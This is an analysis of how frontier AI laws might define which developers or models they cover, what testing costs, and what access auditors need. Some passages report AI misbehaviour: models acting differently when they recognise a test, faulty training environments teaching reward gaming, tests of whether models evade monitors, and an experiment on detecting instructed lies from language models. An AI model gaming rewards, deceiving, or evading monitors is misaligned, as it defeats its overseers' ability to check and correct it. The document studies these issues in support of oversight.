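*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Research spending would be a better measure of a developer's size than revenue, because it includes the cost of experiments and abandoned models, which a FLOP total leaves out.

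Rules for whole companies can also cover models that a developer uses only internally. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Duties that begin at release, such as SB 53's transparency report, come too late if the developer is already using the model to help build its successor.

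A threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would easily include OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024, and exclude the small company, which spends a twentieth of the threshold. The rule would still cover the leading developers as efficiency improves, as long as they spend their savings on more research. But if the cost of a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $11 million in three years, so developers below the threshold could soon do it.

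Accountants can verify a company's total spending, but they would need a definition of AI research to decide which spending counts. A carmaker may spend billions on driving software without building a general-purpose model. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, because they want to limit the computing power that AI companies use to improve their models' abilities. Their definition is meant to work even when companies relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat activities that need little computation as negligible. But a small company's advantage might come from one of those activities, such as testing a clever idea in small experiments.

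A similar dispute affects how regulators count FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide much of their work if the rules omit discarded branches of development or count only the end-to-end training run. It also recommends counting the teacher models used in distillation. If the small company had trained on the outputs of a leader's model, counting that model's compute could put the company above 10^25 FLOP, even though it might be unable to find out how much compute the teacher took.

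### Thresholds on measured capabilities

A capability threshold applies to any model that can do a specified thing, however little it cost to train. Some developers already use such thresholds in their safety policies. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

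Efficiency gains do not weaken a capability threshold. If last year's leading model was above the threshold, the small company's equally capable model should be too. But as costs fall, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year, and the regulator's workload grows. The benefit of regulating each new developer also shrinks once anyone can download a model with the same ability.

The main practical difficulty is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. The result depends on how many attempts the tester allows and what tools the model has, so it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to test thoroughly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

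Legislators worried about a particular danger need a test for that danger. A general index would miss a specialised protein-design tool that might be dangerous but could not answer most of the index's questions. It might also include a capable model that could answer few questions about weapons.

Without a defined test, officials have to judge case by case. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Officials who work this way can respond to a small developer as quickly as to a large one, but developers can't tell in advance whether they will be affected. Regulation would be more predictable if an agency had the power to write and revise a test. In the United States, that power would have to be consistent with recent Supreme Court decisions that limit how freely agencies interpret statutes,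 as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses.

### Combining the tests

A law can regulate developers that meet both of two conditions or those that meet either one, and this choice can matter more than the exact thresholds. The table compares the small company with two others. The efficient leader has billions in revenue, spends billions on research and trained its best model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The industrial company also has billions in revenue, but spends $200 million a year on AI research and used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model.

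| Rule | Small company | Efficient leader | Industrial company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than a tenth of the largest run | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| As capable as last year's best model | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
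| More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than 10^25 FLOP and a large developer | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the regulator | Covered only if designated | Covered | Covered, but can contest it |

Anthropic has recommended the second-to-last rule since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he cannot see their figures. The lower threshold would make the law apply again to a leading developer that trains efficiently. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset only about two years of that decline.

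A two-stage rule could cover the small company without imposing the full duties on everyone. Developers above a low compute threshold would have to take a short standard test, and their other duties would depend on the result. The EU could use its existing 10^23 FLOP figure for general-purpose models as the first threshold, since the small company used 60 times as much. But if the compute needed to match that company's model fell tenfold each year, a developer could do so with less than 10^23 FLOP in under two years. If it fell threefold each year, that would take under four years. The regulator would still have to lower the first threshold or use its power to call in models that fall below it.

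### Limits based on pretraining loss

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on pretraining loss would not need constant revision to keep up with training efficiency. If a new dataset lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the loss limit would still cover the model, but a compute threshold might not.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026 to support his proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI systems. Such limits are stricter than the thresholds in current law, but a regulator could also use loss to decide which developers have extra duties.

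He argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data, so loss, which measures how well the model predicts, can summarise a wide range of abilities in one number. Loss also remains useful after models have mastered most benchmarks, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress seems to come from efficiency.

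A trigger set at last year's best loss would cover the small company if the company succeeded through better pretraining, but probably not if it started with a weaker pretrained model and improved it through distillation and reinforcement learning.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to specific dangers, they do not reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

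### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, writing for Anthropic on 4 December, supports shared measures to slow AI development and agrees that companies must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

His first objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3 but stopped GPT-4.5, which is less capable but has a loss of 0.876. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but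 not the most.

Outsiders cannot reproduce these scores because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is probably too large to result from the choice of benchmarks, and the first reasoning models also made large gains on public ones.

The second objection is that developers can manipulate loss. Companies usually tune their models to look good on tests, but a company facing a limit on loss would want its model to look bad. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate late in training, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss without making the finished model weaker, and would barely hurt the company because customers do not choose models by their loss. Capability scores are harder to manipulate, because the company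 would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. That argument is weaker for internal models, which have no customers.

In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing that letter, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick immediately. But a company could have legitimate reasons to adopt an unusual tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, so it may be unclear whether such a change counts as manipulation.

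Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them rewards success can teach a model to earn rewards in unwanted ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

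This is the weakest of his three objections. The evidence is only four models from one company, and Kaplan himself calls the result preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Better pretraining also has risks. OpenAI found that models with lower loss could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

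Neither company's proposal would stop efficiency research. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers under a loss limit would keep finding better training methods and save them for later. If training efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, as estimated, a six-month halt would produce unused gains of 1.7-fold to 3.2-fold. A company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once, and a leak would pass them to competitors. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare and companies could add further limits later.

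### What Anthropic proposes and how outsiders could check

Four days before Kaplan's post, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures. The first is a score for general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured after all training is complete. The second is a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. The third tracks how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also plans to watch how much model development is done by AI and whether monitoring improves.

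These measures would support Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days between training an internal model that advances the frontier and using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model during that time. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Checking a loss figure takes very little computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP to read 10 million tokens, which one H100 can do in less than two hours. The auditor also needs access to the pretrained model and a collection of text that no developer has trained on. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared dataset. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the effect of different tokenizers. A company that trains heavily on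 code would still do better on code than one that does not, so the mix of texts could favour one developer over another.

To detect manipulation, auditors would have to read the company's training algorithms and inspect its datasets. They could also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities the developer hid. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would do these checks or settle disputes.

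Kaplan's measures require even more access. He relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and can test models it has not released. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting them. The evaluators would need to test all models under the same conditions, because Anthropic measured its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, 179.4 to 176.4, may therefore mean little. It is even harder to verify how much AI speeds up research, because most of the evidence is in the company's own records of who did what.

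Neither scheme would bind the small company unless it chose to join, which matters more the longer a limit lasts. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by roughly two to seven months on most measures, so if the leaders stopped for six months, several followers could reach the same level. The leaders would then have to persuade those followers to accept the limit too, or lose their lead by keeping to it.

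## Cheaper model use and the cost of testing

Capability thresholds and embedded evaluators both depend on someone testing the newest models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, but outsiders who test the newest models pay as much as before or more, because these models are often larger and write far more to solve each task. Almost anyone can now pay for a simple question-and-answer test, but running long tasks often enough to get reliable results can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

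### How fast the price of a given score falls

Companies charge by the token for model use, so running a benchmark costs the number of tokens multiplied by their price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) collects both figures. The token prices are those of the cheapest provider of each model, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website dated April 2024 to November 2025. The token counts come from Epoch AI's benchmark runs. The paper has 138 prices for 93 models on the science test GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software.

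They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the change in price over time at a constant score. The main estimates use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model, since a cost-conscious customer would choose among these.

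| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, best-value models | 90 percent interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes the possibility of no fall, so the evidence is weakest for the long practical tasks that auditors increasingly need.

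Prices can fall because chips improve, because methods improve or because sellers accept lower profits. To isolate better methods, the study looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. After adjusting for hardware prices, which fell 30 percent a year, the study attributes a little over a threefold drop each year to better methods, including distillation and designs that run only part of the model for each token. Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate, 49 percent more speed per dollar each year, would give almost the same answer. But with every open-weight model included, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which means no improvement, so the threefold gain applies to the best-value models,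 not the typical one.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was much higher. It found in 2025 that the token price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, with a median of 50. The estimate excluded reasoning models, which use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to having counted tokens, covered a later period and used a larger sample. Counting tokens probably explains little of the gap for the older models. When Epoch AI compared the fall in token prices with the fall in the full cost of running a benchmark for six trends, the largest discrepancy was 400-fold a year against 200-fold.

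Estimates from 2026 are closer to the lower range. In February, Epoch AI put the decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and warned that it might slow because there is probably a limit to how small a capable model can be. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a fall of 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

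In individual cases, costs can fall much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question, a figure that Tabarrok (2026) also cites in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. This implies that the cost fell more than 80-fold a year. The cost of a 200-question test would drop from $60 to 8 cents.

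### Why the newest model costs more to test

Customers benefit from these trends by switching to a newer, cheaper model that does the same job, but an auditor who has to find out what one particular model does cannot switch. Waiting for a discount rarely helps, because developers seldom change the price of a closed model after release; Gundlach and colleagues found one such change in their data.

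Four quantities determine what an evaluator pays:

bill = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

In the invented example below, an evaluator gives 100 programming tasks to the best model of one year and then to the best model of the next. The middle column shows what it would cost in the second year to test a cheaper model that only matches the first year's best.

| | Best model, year 1 | Equally able model, year 2 | Best model, year 2 |
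|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $5 |
| Bill | $600 | $60 | $3,000 |

The old ability costs a tenth as much as before. The best model's tokens cost half as much, but the model uses ten times as many, so the evaluator pays five times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Across all models, the cost of testing rose for GPQA Diamond and stayed about level on average for SWE-bench Verified, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task in its most intensive setting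 on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles.

Some of the progress on benchmarks comes from higher spending. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast when the study held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The effect was much smaller for AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and programming without making each answer more expensive.

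A model can use more tokens because it works harder at the same task or because it attempts a longer one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates the two by comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge. A model that costs ten times as much to run on a job that takes a person ten times as long has not become less economical, so someone buying labour has good reason not to worry about rising bills. Evaluators have more reason to worry, because they have to move to longer tasks once models have mastered the short ones, and they have no finished work to sell.

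Evaluators could save money by stopping each attempt early, but they might miss an ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that tests with modest computing budgets understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. It has since run frontier models with large budgets on tests of software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, and found that a fixed budget can systematically understate ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that when a score stops rising with more computing, the cause may be a limit on time or steps rather than the model's ability.

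A careful evaluator measures performance at several budgets to see whether it is still rising as spending increases. If each budget is ten times the last, testing at three levels costs 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 units, and the largest accounts for 90 percent of the total. The largest budget is also the most important one to test, because a determined criminal or a foreign government may spend more on one task than any benchmark allows.

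### What tests of long tasks cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public project that tests AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, under the same conditions. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is about $1.84 per attempt. An independent reproduction of this kind of testing cost $46,000, so HAL's total is probably typical.

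Evaluation costs vary widely around the averages. The table gives Hugging Face's figures for the cost of one evaluation of one model or agent. Many are for models released in 2024 and 2025, and testing a frontier model from late 2026 may cost more or less.

| Test | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 software faults | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require tools and web searches | $8–2,829 |
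| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research problems for up to 8 hours each | $140–840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Paying more doesn't reliably get a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent. An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do can't tell beforehand which combination will perform best, and so has to pay to test several.

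Token prices matter less for some tests. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each competition, or 1,800 GPU-hours in all, which accounts for $2,700 of the $5,500 cost. Better inference methods don't reduce this GPU cost. Better chips would, but their price-performance improves by only about 50% a year, and evaluators may respond by giving agents faster machines.

Evaluators also pay human experts to do the same tasks, which gives them a baseline for interpreting the model's score. RE-Bench used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, those attempts would cost up to $85,000, about a hundred times the maximum cost of testing one model on RE-Bench ($840). An evaluator can reuse a baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy for them, but then needs a new one, and experts' wages do not fall 10-fold a year.

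Repeating tests multiplies their cost. Most published results come from a single run, though agents often fail at a task they completed the time before. On one customer-service benchmark, performance dropped from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in every one of eight runs. Running HAL's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000.

Safety auditors have a harder problem because the failures that worry them may be rare. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor needs about 3/*p* attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

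| Frequency of the failure | Attempts needed | At $1.84 each (HAL average) | At $400 each (one PaperBench paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $12 million |

These figures cover a single scenario, and auditors would want to test many. A failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts is still worth finding in a product that handles millions of requests a day. Auditors can look for such failures in short conversations at a reasonable price, but not in tasks that take an agent many hours.

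### An audit that cost $1,465

Thorough testing can also be cheap. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, really improves from training on its own answers. The paper calls this an audit, though it tests a scientific claim rather than a company's compliance with safety rules.

Each of the three main audits covered 1,163 mathematics problems. The model attempted every problem 128 times before training and another 128 times after each of three training rounds, giving about 595,000 answers per audit. Together the three audits produced 2.44 billion tokens and cost $1,465 including training, or about 60 cents per million tokens.

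| Part of the study | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three main audits | $1,465 |
| Audits on two smaller sets of problems | $248 |
| Comparison of training methods under matched conditions | $415 |
| Reinforcement learning runs | $266 |
| Repeats with different random seeds | $282 |
| Measurements of random noise | $340 |
| Pilots, construction of the benchmark and small tests | About $155 |
| Total | $3,171 |

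Generating many answers per problem was worth the cost. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on 200 problems, with one answer per problem each time, it seemed to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and learned to solve six, although the model was the same. With 128 answers per problem, it seemed to have lost one and gained none. Even so, 128 failures in a row on a problem show only that the model's success rate on that problem is probably below 2.3 percent.

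A university group can therefore afford to repeat tests more often than HAL could, if the model is small, its answers are short and a program can check them. The average answer in this study was about 1,400 tokens long. Claude Opus 4.1, a frontier model of 2025, cost $75 per million output tokens. At that price, the study's output would have cost about $183,000, or $3.7 million if the answers had been 20 times as long.

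Small open-weight models still deserve this kind of attention, since anyone can download them and they can't be recalled afterwards. Xu and colleagues also point out that an auditor can calculate the cost of testing in advance from the number of problems, attempts and checkpoints and the typical answer length. A regulator could use the same calculation to decide how much testing to require.

### Who can pay

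Hugging Face argues that money now limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does when they try to test frontier agents. It gives no budgets to support this, and the three groups are very different. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* makes the narrower claim that the cost of testing reasoning models is a problem for start-ups and academic laboratories.

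Suppose a university group can spend $50,000 a year on running tests, a nonprofit evaluator $1 million and a government institute $10 million. Running all nine of HAL's benchmarks costs about $4,400 per model for one run and about $36,000 for eight.

| Assumed yearly budget | Models tested once on HAL's benchmarks | Models tested eight times | Or PaperBench evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
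| $1 million | 225 | 28 | 105 |
| $10 million | 2,250 | 281 | 1,052 |

On these assumptions, the university group can test one model properly each year. The nonprofit can cover the main releases, and the institute can cover them and still have most of its money left for harder tests. Cheap computing thus matters most to the smallest evaluators. Money would limit the larger ones mainly in testing long tasks and rare failures, where answering a single question can cost over $1 million.

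This agrees with Cottier's (2025) rough estimate, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that thorough and timely testing of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier thinks governments have to spend this money early. An ability that is expensive to demonstrate today will soon be cheap to use, and governments that haven't paid to see it will have little time to prepare. In Epoch AI's illustration, if prices fall tenfold a year, a programming job that first costs $50,000 to do with AI costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. An evaluator who could not afford the first demonstration would learn of the ability at about the time small companies and criminals could pay for it.

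Developers could easily cover all of these bills. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, HAL's $40,000 programme equals about half a minute of spending, the eightfold version just over four minutes, and the assumed institute's whole year a little more than two hours. A developer also runs its own models at cost, while an outside evaluator usually has to pay the developer's profit margin too. If falling prices let both sides run more tests, the developer's advantage does not shrink.

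### Ways to reduce the bill

Evaluators can often get nearly the same result from a much smaller test. Researchers have cut the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. Others ran HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, with 100 to 200 times less computing and ranked the models almost the same way. This works because a few questions account for most of the differences between models.

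According to Hugging Face, agent benchmarks can be shortened by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 before the models' rankings change. A ranking is also not what a safety auditor needs most, since the best-behaved of ten models may still be dangerous. Xu and colleagues show how a small safety test can mislead. With ten harmful requests, training seemed to have made the model 10 percentage points less likely to refuse, but the effect disappeared with 50 requests.

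Adaptive testing saves money by using early results to decide where to spend the rest of the budget. An evaluator can give every model a short test and reserve the expensive one for the best performers, as a version of HELM does. Another approach keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30 and 70 percent of the time, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to show which agent is better. Dropping the tasks that every earlier model failed is risky in an audit, because a new dangerous ability would first appear there. The auditor should keep some of them, even though most attempts will seem wasted.

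Much of the current spending goes to repeating the same tests. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same benchmark on the same model and publish only the final score. Hugging Face wants evaluators to publish full records in a common format, called Every Eval Ever, and estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. Hugging Face uses and promotes that format, but the arithmetic is reasonable. If four organisations each pay $9,500 for the same PaperBench run, sharing one run would save $28,500.

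Shared records help least in the first weeks after a release, when nobody has any to share and decisions about the model are most urgent. Each record also applies to only one version of a model, with one set of tools and one budget. An auditor who relies on a developer's own results saves money but gives up the independent check, although a complete record lets the auditor repeat a random sample of the tests and look for discrepancies. Publishing the tasks with the records also creates a problem, because developers may train later models on those tasks.

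A developer could instead give evaluators free use of its models. This would cost the developer very little, and evaluators would then pay only for GPUs, experts and staff. But they would depend on the company they are assessing. A developer that dislikes a report could cut the next allowance, or set it high enough for question tests but too low for long tasks, which would make its model look less capable than it is. Credits from a public fund or an industry-wide levy would avoid dependence on any one company, as long as the developer could not choose who receives them.

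The last possibility is to have AI systems do the evaluators' work, as they already do in part. PaperBench uses a model to grade each attempt against a detailed list of criteria, at $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini. Grading with the stronger o1 would cost about $830 per paper, more than twice the cost of the attempt itself. In *Phantom Gains*, an AI coding assistant wrote the testing software and ran and monitored the experiments, while the researchers designed them and interpreted the results.

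Cheaper models should reduce the cost of writing tasks, running them and reading the records. But automating a test doesn't fix its faults. On one version of an airline customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. On two of HAL's benchmarks, about 40 percent of the runs encountered errors in the test environment. People have to find such faults before anyone can trust the scores, and they have to check that the AI grader doesn't share the blind spots of the model it grades. The grader also has to recognise success at tasks near the limit of what the best models can do, which may require an expensive new model.

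## What auditors need besides cheap computing power

Computing power is seldom the main obstacle to auditing a frontier AI company. An auditor also needs skilled staff, time, enough independence to publish bad news, and access to models and records that the company controls. The online publication Tech Policy Press points out that private companies largely control both the data and the computing power that auditing requires. Cheaper chips and models can reduce an auditor's bills, but they don't give auditors the right to inspect a closed model.

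### Levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access a developer can give into four kinds. Of these, grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both.

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions |
| Grey-box | Part of the model's working, such as its written reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations |
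| White-box | All activations, the parameters and the design |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and versions of the model without safeguards |

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next as the network processes an input. Hidden layers are the layers between the input and the output.

In January 2026, most outside testers had only black-box access, often for a few weeks before a release. They also faced low limits on how fast they could send queries. Some developers updated the model during a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

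Testing a model shows how it behaves under the tester's conditions. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, checks whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. A company's public chatbot might refuse every dangerous request in testing while the company's staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards, or while its model parameters are stored on a poorly protected server. To find such problems, an auditor has to read incident reports and records of computing use, and talk to employees. METR did some of this in 2025 when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff.

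Outsiders can still learn a lot without special access. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Third parties examined bias and harmful content more rigorously than developers did, but only developers could say where the training data came from, what the model cost, or how its content moderators were treated.

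### An experiment with access, queries and detectors

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each resource improves an audit. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They varied how many of the audited model's layers the probe could read (access), how many queries it could learn from (data) and how many parameters it had (compute). They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

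The probe had three tasks:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The team trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that give a yes-or-no answer, on synthetic data about two groups. The probe had to estimate the difference between the groups' average predictions, Δ = |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0]|, from 4 to 100 queries.
- **Catching swapped responses.** With another 1,500 classifiers, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the response to a different input. The swap reversed the answer but kept the classifier's apparent confidence about the same. The probe had to tell honest responses from swapped ones.
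- **Detecting lies.** The team used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

The table gives the mean error for the fairness gap and AUROC for the other tasks. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

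| | Fairness gap (error) | Swapped responses (AUROC) | Lies (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More access | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Rises by about 0.19 in all, from 0.50 | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less |
| More queries | Falls by 0.04–0.10 with probes of 10,000 parameters or more | Rises up to about 100 queries per model | 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
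| Larger probe | Falls by 0.02–0.10 | Hardly changes beyond the smallest probes | Rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts and a probe 25 times larger |

A fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so seeing inside the model adds little. If each group receives half of *n* queries and the model answers yes about half the time for each, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100. Anyone can calculate this difference without a probe, so the benefit of a larger probe may partly come from the choice to use a neural network.

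Access matters most for swapped responses, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it. The score rose by 0.08 when the probe had access to the classifier's raw numerical output, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first, which is closest to the input and probably keeps the most information about it.

Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between resources. They draw a line through all the combinations that produce equally good audits, like a contour line on a map, and its slope shows how much of one resource can replace another. In lie detection, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave an average score of 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Adding one layer therefore improved detection more than a thirtyfold increase in data. The rate varied between models, and with Mistral more data could make up for missing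 layers. For swapped responses, the probe did no better than chance at the lowest level of access, however many queries or parameters it had.

A developer that wants to keep its model's activations secret could offer an auditor more queries instead of access to them, but only for some kinds of audit. The contour lines are based on the best of the 64 runs, so a typical auditor would do somewhat worse than they show.

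More seriously, even with the most data and full access, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. When a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details particular to their training examples. An auditor of a frontier model has to look for deception that nobody has labelled in advance, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

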